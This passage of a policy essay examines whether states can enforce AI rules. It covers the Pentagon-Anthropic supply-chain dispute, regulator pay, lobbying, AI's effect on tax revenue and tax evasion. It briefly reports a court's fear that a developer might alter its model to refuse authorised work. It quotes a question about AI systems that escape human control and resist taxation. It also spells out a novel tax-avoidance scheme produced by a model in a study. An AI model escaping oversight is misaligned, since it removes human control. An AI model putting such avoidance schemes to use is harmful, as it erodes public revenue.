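A state that is good at watching its citizens may still be bad at supervising AI companies. Police can record faces with a street camera, but a developer's test results are on its own servers, and the regulator has to know what to ask for. A police force and its supplier also both want the product to work, while a safety regulator may want the company to delay or withdraw it.

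Surveillance contracts can also strengthen the suppliers. Beraja and colleagues found that companies in China that won their first security contract after a period of local unrest had produced about ten more software products two years later, an increase of 49%. They also became more likely to export. The state's gain in capacity relative to protesters therefore doesn't imply a gain relative to the companies.

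A state can also come to depend on its AI suppliers, as a 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, showed. Anthropic's terms banned using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later court opinion, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded in February that the company accept "all lawful uses", and it refused. In March, he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

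Anthropic sued, and the courts reached different results under different laws. In August, a federal judge in California found that one supply chain risk designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. The majority said the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

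The Pentagon could not make Anthropic accept its terms, and the 180-day deadline suggests that it could not replace Claude immediately. But it could exclude the company and buy from other American developers, an option that countries without their own frontier developers do not have. An AI regulator's dependence would be more awkward if it used a company's model to evaluate that company's products. It could reduce the risk by using models from several suppliers or running an open-weight model on its own computers.

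Those who think AI favours the state can reply that supervising a dozen companies should be much easier than watching a whole population. Officials can visit their offices, question employees under oath and threaten executives with personal liability. China has shown that it can discipline even its largest technology firms. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, largely disappeared from public view for months after criticising financial regulators in 2020, an absence that Beraja and colleagues describe as a detention. In 2021 the government fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, or about $2.8 billion. In both cases it relied on its ordinary legal and political power, with little help from facial recognition. Courts in a democracy would restrict that power, as the California ruling shows.

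This is a good reply on punishment, but it does less to show that states can detect and prove a breach. An inspector with a warrant can enter a developer's office and still not know which safety test the staff skipped. The Pentagon did not have this problem with Anthropic because the restrictions it objected to were in the company's terms, whereas a safety regulator often has to look for things that a company has reasons to hide.

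## The case that enforcement capacity is a political choice

Some people think the state's enforcement capacity depends less on AI than on whether governments fund, staff and reform their agencies. They differ from both those who fear AI will erode that capacity and those who expect AI to strengthen it, since both groups treat the technology as the main influence. An agency that takes nine months to hire an engineer will struggle whatever tools it can buy.

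### Slow organisations

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) makes the general argument that institutions are a source of stability but need serious reform. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. They argue that many AI executives, and some of the industry's fiercest critics, wrongly assume superintelligence would remove these limits, while people who want to protect existing institutions from AI wrongly treat those institutions as fixed.

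In their medical example, AI may discover drugs faster, but patients will not benefit much sooner if clinical trials still take years, so the next problem is making trials more efficient. The same reasoning applies to an AI regulator, which gains little from a model that can read a million internal documents if buying the model takes two years.

The argument builds on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor. They reject technological determinism, the idea that a technology determines its own course through society, and predict that AI's largest economic and social effects will take decades. In slides of the same title based on the essay, Narayanan compares AI with electricity, which factories could use to full advantage only after they reorganised.

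If companies also need years to reorganise, agencies have more time to adapt than Hammond's scenario gives them. But frontier developers will likely adopt their own products faster than most companies, so their regulator has less time than most. Criminals may not need to reorganise at all. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption.

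### Why laws fail after they pass

Jennifer Pahlka, a former US deputy chief technology officer, argues in her 2023 book *Recoding America* that laws often fail because politicians care about making policy and neglect carrying it out. They treat implementation as "a sort of detail that less important people should deal with", she said in WBUR's *'Recoding America' author Jennifer Pahlka on how we can reshape our government* (2024). They also keep adding rules and rarely remove any. In City Journal's *Recoding Government*, she recalls an unemployment claims processor who was still learning the rules after 17 years in the department.

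Pahlka (2024), in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, explains how a sensible law turns into an obstacle. The federal information security law, FISMA, gives software teams a menu of about 300 security measures, from which they are meant to choose the ones that suit their project. But several layers of managers have to approve the launch. Few of them can judge which measures matter, and all of them fear blame if hackers get in, so they insist on all 300. This can add months or even years to a project, and it leaves less time for testing, which makes the software less secure.

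Hiring works in a similar way. In 2017, a Pentagon technology team held a contest to find security flaws in its software, and Jack Cable beat 600 other researchers. The team encouraged him to apply for a job. A human resources officer who did not recognise the programming tools on his résumé rejected him at the first stage, and the department advised him to sell computers at Best Buy for a few years. Senior officials had to intervene repeatedly before he got the job. The officer was following rules that were meant to prevent favouritism but left the screening to people who could not judge the candidates.

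Governments have long outsourced their technology, so many officials do not understand their own systems. When Pahlka worked with California's unemployment department in 2020, none of its 5,000 staff knew how its computer systems worked as a whole, and it had spent eleven years trying to buy a replacement. Officials in that position tend to ask their vendors what their departments need.

AI could help clear away some of this. New Jersey's unemployment programme has 7,119 pages of active regulations, and Pahlka says in ChinaTalk's *Jen Pahlka* that AI makes simplifying them much easier. But she adds that AI cannot get its rewrites passed into law. Nearly every bad rule has defenders, including businesses that make money from it.

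Pahlka's best evidence that leadership matters is a comparison between two federal agencies. The tax authority built a free filing tool, Direct File, with an internal team, and 90% of surveyed users rated it excellent or above average. The Department of Education relied on traditional contracting for its new student aid form and lost track of 70,000 emails containing documents that applicants needed. These are only two projects, and they also differed in other ways. The Trump administration dropped Direct File before the 2026 filing season, which supports her view that capacity is a choice.

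Most of Pahlka's cases involve public services, where the agency and the applicant usually want the same result. A company under investigation has reasons to resist, and some of the procedures that slow an agency also protect the company's right to answer an allegation. A regulator that skipped them might work faster but lose in court. Reformers therefore have to distinguish procedures that make a decision fair from those that only protect officials from blame.

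### The pay gap

Pahlka thinks people overstate the importance of pay, because most agencies need staff who can use AI models, and far more people can do that than can build them. This is less true of a frontier AI regulator, which needs some of the same specialists as the companies it supervises.

Those companies pay far more. Anthropic spent an average of $106,920 per employee per month on compensation in the third quarter of 2026, according to Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*. That is about $1.28 million a year, though it is a cost to the company, not a typical salary, and stock awards can inflate such averages when a company's value is rising. US federal pay tops out at around $250,000, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. That is about a fifth of Anthropic's average. Transformer's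 *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office was advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in autumn 2025, although EU staff pay little tax.

A government could afford to close this gap for a small agency. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has argued that the AI Office's safety and compliance units need at least 200 people. Paying 200 people Anthropic's average pay would cost about $257 million a year, roughly 0.1% of the EU budget. The obstacle is political, because few legislators would want to pay a model evaluator three times as much as the US president, who earns $400,000.

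Britain shows that a government can recruit AI experts without matching company pay. When it set up its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, it offered salaries of £85,000 to £135,000, while the average civil servant in London earned about £39,000, The Stack reported. The institute started with £100 million in funding, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. It could also hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles, whereas the AI Office requires EU citizenship. By August 2025 the institute had about 250 staff, some 90 of them technical. But it has no law to enforce, so its success doesn't show that those experts could win a case against a developer.

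People move between AI companies and public bodies in both directions. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for the British institute, and Simon Möller went from Google to the AI Office. Public bodies also compete with each other for staff, and at least two AI Office employees moved to the British institute in 2025. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that AI companies have recruited from US intelligence agencies to protect themselves against foreign spies. Universities are losing people too. Frazier (2026) warns in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build.

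These examples do not show whether governments are losing more experts than they gain. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?*, a study of 27 former officials, found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers instead of redirecting them. This is some evidence that a federal AI job is not mainly a route into a new career, but these officials managed their own agencies' use of AI and did not regulate developers.

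The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models, has problems beyond pay. The America First Policy Institute notes that no statute authorises the center and that it lacks appropriate funding. The center's head resigned in July 2026 after three months, without giving a reason (Collins, 2026, *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*). By November it still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Congress and the White House could fix most of these problems without any new technology.

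### How AI money shapes the choice

One objection is that AI companies influence what politicians choose. Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to its disclosures, much of it on issues other than AI. OpenAI and Anthropic spent roughly $3 million each. Election spending is larger. Leading the Future, a political group that wants a single federal AI framework instead of separate state laws, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections.

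Governments also want the growth that AI investment brings. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US economic growth in the first half of 2025, although it made up only about 4% of the economy. This probably overstates how much growth depended on AI, because the United States imports much of the equipment and other spending might have grown if AI investment had not. Still, the figure gives politicians a reason to avoid upsetting AI companies.

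Research on regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates, suggests how this influence might work. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally get the regulation they want. Each company has a lot at stake and can organise easily, while each citizen has little at stake and pays little attention. Companies also supply much of the information officials use. According to Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully*, Congress often gets its AI expertise from industry lobbyists, the executive branch and a small group of nominally independent experts.

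The prospect of an industry job can also affect officials, but the evidence is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the US securities regulator who later joined law firms defending its targets had generally enforced the rules more aggressively, perhaps to show their skills. A revolving door between AI companies and their regulators could therefore weaken enforcement or make it more expert.

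New York's RAISE Act suggests that industry influence may affect the details of a law. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation. After technology companies lobbied against it, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to a version that December that lowered the limit to $1 million, though lobbying may not have been the only reason for the change. If a developer has a 60% chance of being punished, the original maximum would deter a breach worth $5 million, while the final one would deter only breaches worth less than $600,000. The change cut the law's maximum deterrent by nine-tenths without changing the agency's budget.

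Even so, the companies do not always win. California enacted S.B. 53 over the objections of industry groups, and in July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That month, more than forty European companies asked the EU to pause the AI Act for two years, but the rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August. The industry later won a delay to the rules for high-risk systems. Public opinion helps explain the companies' defeats. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development.

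The industry is also divided. Anthropic supported S.B. 53 and in February 2026 gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. S.B. 53 has a revenue test that spares smaller developers its strictest duties. This makes Anthropic's support for the law harder to explain as a follower of Stigler might, by arguing that large companies often like rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to meet.

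If AI companies use their profits to win weaker penalties or smaller budgets for regulators, then AI is eroding enforcement capacity through politics, and the erosion thesis and the political explanation are both right. But oil companies and banks have lobbied against their regulators for generations. Blaming AI in particular would require showing that AI companies have more influence than other industries of similar size, or that governments depend on them more.

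### What would count against this view

If capacity is mainly a political choice, agencies with good funding and flexible hiring should keep up with the companies they regulate, while neglected agencies fall behind. If AI itself erodes capacity, even well-funded agencies should fall behind.

Since this erosion could be relative, capacity has to be measured by the share of new models an agency can test, not by its total budget. Suppose the budget grows by 20% a year while the total cost of evaluating every new model grows by 50%. After three years, the agency has 73% more money but can test only about half the share it started with. A legislature could increase the budget faster. If coverage recovers, the shortage was a matter of funding, but if it keeps falling because the agency's experts cannot work out what the models are doing, more money for the same work will not solve the problem.

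The British institute is a useful case for judging whether a government can keep up with testing AI, because it has escaped many of the usual limits on pay and hiring. Judging whether a government can also enforce its rules requires an agency with similar advantages and the power to impose penalties. Most American states are far from having one. The Federation of American Scientists points out that they are passing AI laws without the expertise usually found in federal agencies or large companies, so a failure to enforce those laws would be weak evidence that AI had become too advanced for governments to regulate.

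## Does AI shrink the revenue that pays for government?

Governments need revenue to fund their regulators, and rich countries raise much of it by taxing wages. In the United States, taxes on labour provide about two-thirds of federal revenue, according to *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026), a brief from the research organisation RAND. Brookings' *Future tax policy* puts the share at about three quarters, and Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI* puts it at 84%. The 84% figure counts all income tax as a tax on workers, although some of it falls on dividends and capital gains. In Britain, income tax and national insurance made up 42% of revenue in 2024/25.

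### The tax-base channel

When a company replaces a worker with software, the money it used to pay in wages goes to its shareholders, to the software's supplier or to customers through lower prices. The government can still tax the profits, but most rich countries tax income from capital less heavily than income from work. Automation can therefore shrink revenue as a share of the economy even if nobody evades tax. This is the tax-base channel (a tax base is the income, spending or property that a government taxes).

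Suppose a government taxes labour income at 40% and capital income at 20%, and workers receive 60% of value added, which is the total income the economy generates. Revenue is then

0.40 × 60 + 0.20 × 40 = 32.0% of value added.

If AI lowers the workers' share to 57%, revenue becomes

0.40 × 57 + 0.20 × 43 = 31.4% of value added.

The loss of 0.6 points is the three-point fall in labour's share multiplied by the 20-point gap between the two tax rates. But if the same technology makes the economy 12% larger, revenue for every 100 of original value added rises from 32.0 to about 35.2, an increase of 10%. The government then has more money, although it collects a smaller share of the economy. Whether it can do more depends on what it buys. If the salaries it pays also rose by 12%, it could afford about 2% fewer people.

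### A budget for the European Union

Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, estimated the size of this effect for the EU. They start from an identity for the government's deficit before interest payments, as a share of value added:

deficit = E − tL × L − tK × (1 − L) − tC × (1 − E) − r

Using their figures for 2023, the terms are as follows:

- E is spending on public services such as health care and education, which was 18.3% of value added.
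- tL × L is revenue from labour. The tax rate was 37.0% and labour's share was 51.9%, which gives 19.2%.
- tK × (1 − L) is revenue from capital. The rate was 19.6% and capital's share was 48.1%, which gives 9.4%.
- tC × (1 − E) is revenue from consumption taxes, which fall only on private purchases. A rate of 19.6% on the remaining 81.7% gives 16.0%.
- r is everything else, meaning other taxes minus cash benefits and other spending. Bastani and colleagues hold it constant as a share of value added.

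With tax rates fixed, automation can change the deficit only through the labour share (L) and spending on public services as a share of the economy (E). A lower labour share makes the deficit worse, so AI can ease the pressure on the budget only if that spending share falls.

In the main scenario, machines and software take over an extra 5% of tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services, and each newly automated task initially costs 20% less. Output grows by 12%. Wages rise by 2.8% while capital income rises by 23%, so labour's share falls by about 4.5 percentage points. If the government lets public services grow in line with what households want, the deficit rises by 0.87 points. Almost all of this increase comes from changes in the tax base. The rest is because public services need a lot of labour, which has become more expensive.

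The deficit instead falls by 1.54 points if the government provides exactly the same services as before, because the economy grows by 14% and services take up a smaller share of it. Public services could grow by 7.3% without changing the deficit, compared with the 11.3% they would grow if they followed demand.

If public services automate as quickly as the private sector, the deficit still rises, by a slightly larger 0.92 points, because the extra income goes to lightly taxed capital while demand for services grows with the economy. The gap between the tax rates on labor and capital matters more. In the main scenario, the deficit rises by 1.43 points in Slovakia, where the gap is about 29 points, and by 0.41 points in Luxembourg, where it is about 7.

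These are scenarios, not forecasts. The model assumes full employment, so it leaves out the taxes that unemployed people would stop paying and the benefits they would claim. On the other hand, the main results could overstate the deficit because they assume that cash benefits such as pensions, which came to 17.6% of value added in 2023, grow as fast as the economy. If these benefits rose only as fast as wages, their share would fall by about 1.5 points, more than enough to cancel the increase in the deficit. But pensioners would then fall behind the rest of the economy, and they could vote against a government that let this happen.

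### When the owners live abroad

The main scenario also assumes that EU residents own all the capital. This is doubtful for AI, since most leading developers are American or Chinese. Bastani and colleagues therefore tried a version in which foreign investors finance all the capital that automation adds. Their results, in percentage points of value added, depend heavily on which country taxes the income.

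| Who owns the new capital, and who taxes it | Services follow demand | Services stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| EU residents own it | +0.87 | −1.54 |
| Foreigners own it and pay tax at home | +2.9 | +2.9 |
| Foreigners own it and pay tax where they use it | +0.8 | +0.2 |

In the second row, the EU cannot tax the profits, and it also loses the consumption tax that local owners would have paid when they spent those profits. Holding public services fixed is no longer enough to protect the budget. In the third row, European governments tax the profits before they leave the EU, which prevents most of the damage.

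A simulation by the Windfall Trust, a group that studies how to share the gains from AI, gives a gloomier range. In *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, Ieong, Saputra and colleagues modelled an average OECD country over ten years. Total tax revenue was roughly flat in their best scenario and fell by up to 15% in their worst, or by up to 28% after subtracting the cost of supporting displaced workers. They point out that some gains reach people as lower prices or free services, which income taxes can't capture. They also argue that governments entirely lose the right to tax AI profits if the companies are headquartered abroad, which is too strong as a general rule because countries can change where they tax profits, though often only by agreement with other countries.

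The United States, by contrast, has more income to tax when American AI companies earn profits in Europe. As with computing power, some of the fiscal capacity that most states lose could therefore go to another state.

### Taxing an economy without work

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, ask how to tax an economy in which machines can do virtually all valuable work. They expect two tax bases to fail, one after the other.

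In the first stage, labour income shrinks but people still consume most of what the economy produces. A government could respond by raising taxes on the remaining wages, but Korinek and Lockwood show that this soon stops helping. If L is labour's share of output and e measures how strongly people's willingness to work responds to their pay after tax, the most that a labour tax can raise, as a share of output, is

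L / (1 + e × L).

If e is 0.5, for example, the maximum is 46% of output when labour's share is 60%, but under 10% when it is 10%. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that wages could still rise in money terms if output grew enough.

They suggest taxing consumption instead. Such a tax applies to spending wherever the money comes from and, unlike a tax on capital income, does not discourage investment. They roughly estimate that the United States would need a rate of 37.5% to replace all its current taxes.

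In the second stage, human consumption also becomes too small a part of the economy to pay for government, because AI systems produce most of the output and absorb a growing share of it, for instance by building more data centres. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax the capital of the AI systems directly. They compare this to harvesting from a growing tree, since taking more now leaves less to grow. In the simplest version of their model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists often put at about 4%.

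These stages also help sort the many proposals for taxing AI. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI companies and automation. A token tax is a charge on the small units of text a model processes or produces. Korinek and Lockwood think it suits the first stage if it applies only to people's private use, when it works like a sales tax. Taxes on compute or robots fall on equipment that businesses use for production, so they would discourage investment and belong mainly in the second stage. In the meantime, governments could buy stakes in AI companies through a public wealth fund, which would pay out most if AI transformed the economy.

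A token tax also needs a seller to collect it. Someone who runs an open-weight model on her own computer buys no tokens, so she wouldn't pay it, though she would still pay a tax on chips or electricity.

Some of these ideas have reached legislatures. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that Virginia lawmakers approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill that would require large AI companies to give stock to a public fund.

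Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, considers the proposed changes less radical than they sound. Most rich countries already have a value-added tax, and most tax profits and dividends whatever economic theory advises. But he asks why AI systems that had escaped human control would "allow" anyone to tax them. This is a serious problem for the second stage, because collecting 4% a year from the owners of nearly all productive capital would take enormous enforcement capacity. A state without that capacity would face more serious problems than lost revenue.

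### How far would wages have to fall?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favours rapid adoption of technology, rejects the idea that AI will shrink government revenue. Its May 2026 paper *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income* calculated how far labour's share would have to drop before US tax revenue fell. It started from a share of 57% and revenue of $4.7 trillion, which ordinary growth would lift to about $4.9 trillion the next year. Labour's share would have to fall to roughly 52% in a single year to cancel that increase, and to about 21% to keep revenue below its original level for ten years. Over the last 73 years, it has fallen by an average of only 0.1% a year.

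ITIF's method is cautious in that it subtracts the lost tax on wages but adds no tax on the profits that replace them. If the government taxed those profits at half the rate on wages, labour's share of income would have to fall about twice as far to cause the same loss of revenue.

However, ITIF measures revenue in dollars, and its growth rate of a little over 4% a year includes inflation. At that rate, the economy is about 50% larger after ten years. A government whose revenue had stayed flat would then collect about a third less of national income than before, while prices and salaries would have risen. ITIF's test would show erosion only if revenue fell in dollars. ITIF and Bastani and colleagues can therefore both be right, just as revenue in the earlier example rose by 10% in money while falling as a share of value added.

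In a RAND brief, Wenger estimates that AI could displace 10 to 15% of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years. If none of those workers found new jobs and all their income went to capital, labour's share of income would fall by roughly 6 to 9 percentage points. That is far too slow to meet ITIF's one-year threshold, but several times faster than the historical decline. The share of revenue lost could exceed the share of hours lost, because Wenger expects highly paid workers such as lawyers and software developers to be affected most, and they pay tax at higher rates. The disagreement is mainly about whether displaced workers will find new jobs. ITIF expects most of them to, as workers did after earlier waves of automation.

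History also gives reason to doubt that a falling labour share must reduce tax revenue. Bastani and colleagues cite research showing that labour's share of corporate income fell by about 5 points worldwide between 1975 and 2012. Yet tax revenue in the average OECD country rose over that period, from a little under 30% of GDP to about a third. Governments changed their taxes, for instance by introducing or raising value-added taxes. The models of fiscal pressure hold tax rates fixed to show what would happen if governments did nothing.

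Governments may find it harder to act quickly. In 2026 the political scientist Ben Ansell wrote a paper on British taxation that ended by discussing how to pay for public services if AI erodes the tax base. He recalls in *Who pays tax after the AI revolution?* (Ansell, 2026) that newspapers ignored that part and attacked a minor proposal that the wealthiest working pensioners should pay slightly more.

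### Would an AI regulator notice?

None of this necessarily affects the enforcement of AI rules, because AI regulators are tiny. According to Faivre and Cen, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation received up to $10 million for 2026, and its parent agency requested $73 million for 2027 for work that includes expanding the center. A government with annual revenue of $4.7 trillion collects $73 million in about eight minutes. In Europe, a deficit increase of 0.87% of value added would be roughly €135 billion a year, almost 3,000 times the AI Office's €46.5 million. Even a government with serious fiscal problems could afford a few hundred specialists if it wanted them. The center's budget was also this small before AI had any visible effect on federal revenue, so a shrinking tax base cannot explain its present shortages.

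Lost revenue could still affect a regulator through general austerity. Finance ministries short of money tend to freeze hiring and cap pay across government, and small agencies have few voters to defend them. After 2010, the British government cut the grant for the Environment Agency's protection work from about £120 million a year to about £40 million within a decade, a far deeper cut than it made to public spending as a whole. AI rules also depend on bigger institutions, such as courts and police forces, which do use a lot of money and labour. World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy* notes that job losses might have little automatic effect on the US budget beyond the effects of changes in growth and income distribution, but would put pressure on politicians to spend more on helping people who lost their jobs.

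The other route is dependence on a few taxpayers, which Drago and Laine warn about. Ireland shows how this can affect enforcement. Ten companies pay about half of its corporation tax, and corporation tax supplies about a quarter of its tax revenue. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect €13 billion in back taxes from Apple, one of the country's largest taxpayers. The Irish government and Apple both challenged the order in court, and they lost in 2024. The government was also defending its right to set its own taxes, so dependence may not fully explain its decision.

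AI could spread this problem to larger countries, and some remedies for lost revenue could make it worse. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026) suggests that policymakers consider regulation, special taxation or nationalisation if a few firms make very large profits by replacing workers. Special taxation and nationalisation would create the same conflict of interest as government stakes in AI companies. A broad consumption tax would avoid this, because the money would come from millions of buyers.

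A regulator can also have its own source of income. Faivre and Cen propose using an AI tax to pay for oversight, and cite the fees that tobacco companies pay towards their regulation by the US Food and Drug Administration. An AI tax would protect the regulator from general budget cuts, but only if the law reserved the money for it. The tax would also have to be a fixed charge or be spread over many companies. Otherwise the regulator would lose income whenever it ordered a large developer to withdraw a model.

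### What data would settle it

Researchers can use national accounts to test whether AI is eroding revenue through the tax-base channel. If it is, labour's share of income should fall first in the industries that use AI most. Revenue should then lag behind output by more in countries with a large gap between labour and capital taxes, such as Slovakia and Greece, than in countries with a smaller gap, such as Luxembourg and the Netherlands. Researchers would have to allow for changes in tax rates, because a government that raised its value-added tax in time would show no loss.

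To test whether dependence on tax revenue from AI companies weakens enforcement, researchers would need to know how much of each country's revenue comes from its largest AI companies. Tax authorities have these figures but seldom publish them by company. With them, researchers could compare countries with high and low dependence to see whether regulators in the more dependent countries open fewer cases against those companies or settle for smaller penalties.

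Showing that lost revenue weakens AI enforcement requires data on the regulators' own budgets. If austerity is weakening enforcement, agencies funded by general taxation should lose staff when revenue falls, while agencies funded by fees should keep theirs. If AI regulators stay small even where revenue is rising, the explanation is what governments choose to fund.

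## Does AI help tax collectors more than tax avoiders?

Tax collection is a good test of a state's capacity to enforce rules, because tax agencies have measured for decades how often people break them. AI could help agencies choose whom to audit, but it could also help taxpayers find loopholes or run companies with fewer employees who might report fraud.

### How governments learned to tax

Until about a century ago, governments in today's rich countries typically collected less than 10% of national income in tax. *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2015) studied 14 of these countries and found that the later increase came entirely from income tax, payroll taxes and value-added tax, which rely on third-party reporting. Someone other than the taxpayer, such as an employer or a bank, tells the state about her income, and employers often withhold the tax as well.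 Older taxes, such as customs duties and property taxes, stayed flat or fell slightly as a share of the economy. War sometimes sped up the change, as Besley and Persson argue, but revenue rose steadily in neutral Sweden too.

People evade much less tax on income that third parties report to the tax authority. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes a field experiment in Denmark on over 40,000 people who filed income tax returns. Officials thoroughly audited a random half of them and found that evasion was close to zero for income reported by third parties but substantial for income that only the taxpayer reported. The following year, randomly chosen people received letters threatening an audit. The letters changed how much self-reported income people declared but had no effect on income reported by third parties. In the United States, the Internal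 Revenue Service estimated in 2012 that people evaded tax on 56% of income with little or no third-party reporting, and on less than 5% of income with substantial reporting.

Audits alone could not achieve this. The IRS audited 1% of individual US returns for 2010 and 0.3% for 2020, according to *The State of Federal Tax Administration in 2026* (Holtzblatt, 2026). At the 2020 rate, even if every audit uncovered any evasion, Becker's condition would require a penalty of more than 300 times the evaded tax if audits were the only way to detect it. Third-party reports let a computer compare every return with the employer's figures, so the chance of detection is high even without an audit.

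Governments can also weaken this system. A 2025 US law created tax deductions for tips and overtime but waived employers' duty to report those amounts for the first year. By mid-April 2026, 25 million filers had claimed the overtime deduction, while Holtzblatt's research centre had estimated that 9% of tax units (roughly, households) would benefit. The two figures use different definitions, but Holtzblatt doubts this explains the gap. Congress waived the reports to give employers time to update payroll systems, so AI was not the cause.

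### Why large companies struggle to hide fraud

An employer could defeat third-party reporting by agreeing with its workers to report lower wages and share the tax they save. *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* uses a model to explain why large companies rarely manage this. They need accurate records to run their business, and many employees see those records. Any one employee might reveal the true wages by accident, after a quarrel with a manager, or for moral reasons.

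If N employees know about a fraud and each has an independent probability ε of revealing it, the probability that it stays hidden is

(1 − ε)^N.

Suppose ε is 1%. The fraud then stays hidden with a probability of 90% among 10 employees, but only 0.7% among 500.

A company that is caught has to pay the evaded tax plus a fine, which the model sets at θ times that tax. Evasion is profitable on average only if

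(1 − (1 − ε)^N) × (1 + θ) < 1.

A fine of 1% of the evaded tax is enough to make evasion unprofitable for the company with 500 employees, but for the company with 10, the fine would have to be about nine and a half times the evaded tax. This could explain why rich countries with few audits and modest fines still collect most of what people owe.

If the larger company automated most of its work and kept only 10 employees, its chance of hiding a fraud would rise from 0.7% to 90%, even with no change to the law or the tax agency. That would be relative erosion caused by AI. An AI developer that used software agents to run its safety tests would likewise have fewer potential whistleblowers.

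The effect may be smaller in practice, because it depends on how many people know about the fraud, which companies can already limit. Kleven and colleagues note that corporate tax evasion mostly takes place through illegal shelters that a few key accountants understand, so a company with 5,000 employees may already be able to confine a scheme to 10 of them. An automated company also still has customers, suppliers and lenders with their own records. Under a value-added tax, both the buyer and the seller report a sale. Dina Pomeranz found that random audit threats in Chile had much less impact on transactions that both sides reported, which suggests that the double reporting was already deterring evasion.

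The paper does not test its model on highly automated companies. Random audits in Denmark found less evasion in firms with more employees, but small businesses also differ from large ones in how much cash they handle and how well they keep records. A better test would follow companies with similar sales as some replaced staff with AI, and use random audits to see whether evasion rose.

### AI as a tax adviser

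Third-party reporting does much less to stop legal tax avoidance, in which people arrange their affairs to owe less tax without hiding anything. Avoidance takes expertise, and many American tax lawyers charge over $1,000 an hour. If AI could do their work, far more people could afford it.

*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested how well language models understand and invent tax strategies. Its dataset, Shelter Check, contains 36 known US strategies, 29 of them from a public IRS register. Public descriptions leave out the details that a taxpayer would need, so tax experts spent at least nine hours on each strategy. They set out the relevant law, the taxpayer's starting position, the goals, the steps and why the strategy arguably works. They also wrote a version of each strategy with one step changed so that it clearly fails.

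The researchers gave these strategies to three reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one test, the models judged whether each strategy was viable, meaning it had a reasonable legal basis even if a court might reject it. A viable strategy can protect a taxpayer from penalties. Without seeing the experts' analysis, each model accepted 34 or 35 of the 36 real strategies, but o3 also accepted 12 of the sabotaged ones, Gemini 14 and Claude 20. In another test, the researchers removed one step from a strategy and asked for a replacement. Even in the best result, the replacement matched the missing step only slightly more than half the time.

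In the hardest test, two older models received only the law, the starting position and the goals, and had to produce a complete strategy. An expert judged that 11 of the 36 strategies from OpenAI's o1-preview would work, as would 7 of those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new, since the researchers searched court decisions and IRS documents and found nothing that suggested it.

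The new strategy uses a common trust fund, a type of pooled investment, and a pair of financial bets in which one gains exactly what the other loses. Suppose a taxpayer owns 90% of the fund, and the bets produce a loss of $1 million and a gain of $1 million. It would work like this:

1. The fund sells the losing bet, which gives the taxpayer a tax loss of $900,000.
2. Other investors put in enough money to reduce her share to 10%.
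3. Later in the same tax year, the fund sells the winning bet, and she has to report a gain of only $100,000.

She can now deduct a net loss of $800,000, although the two bets cancelled each other out. The other investors report most of the gain, so the scheme presumably works best if they pay little tax.

These results are best read as a minimum for what AI can do today, because the models that invented whole strategies date from 2024 and models have improved greatly since.

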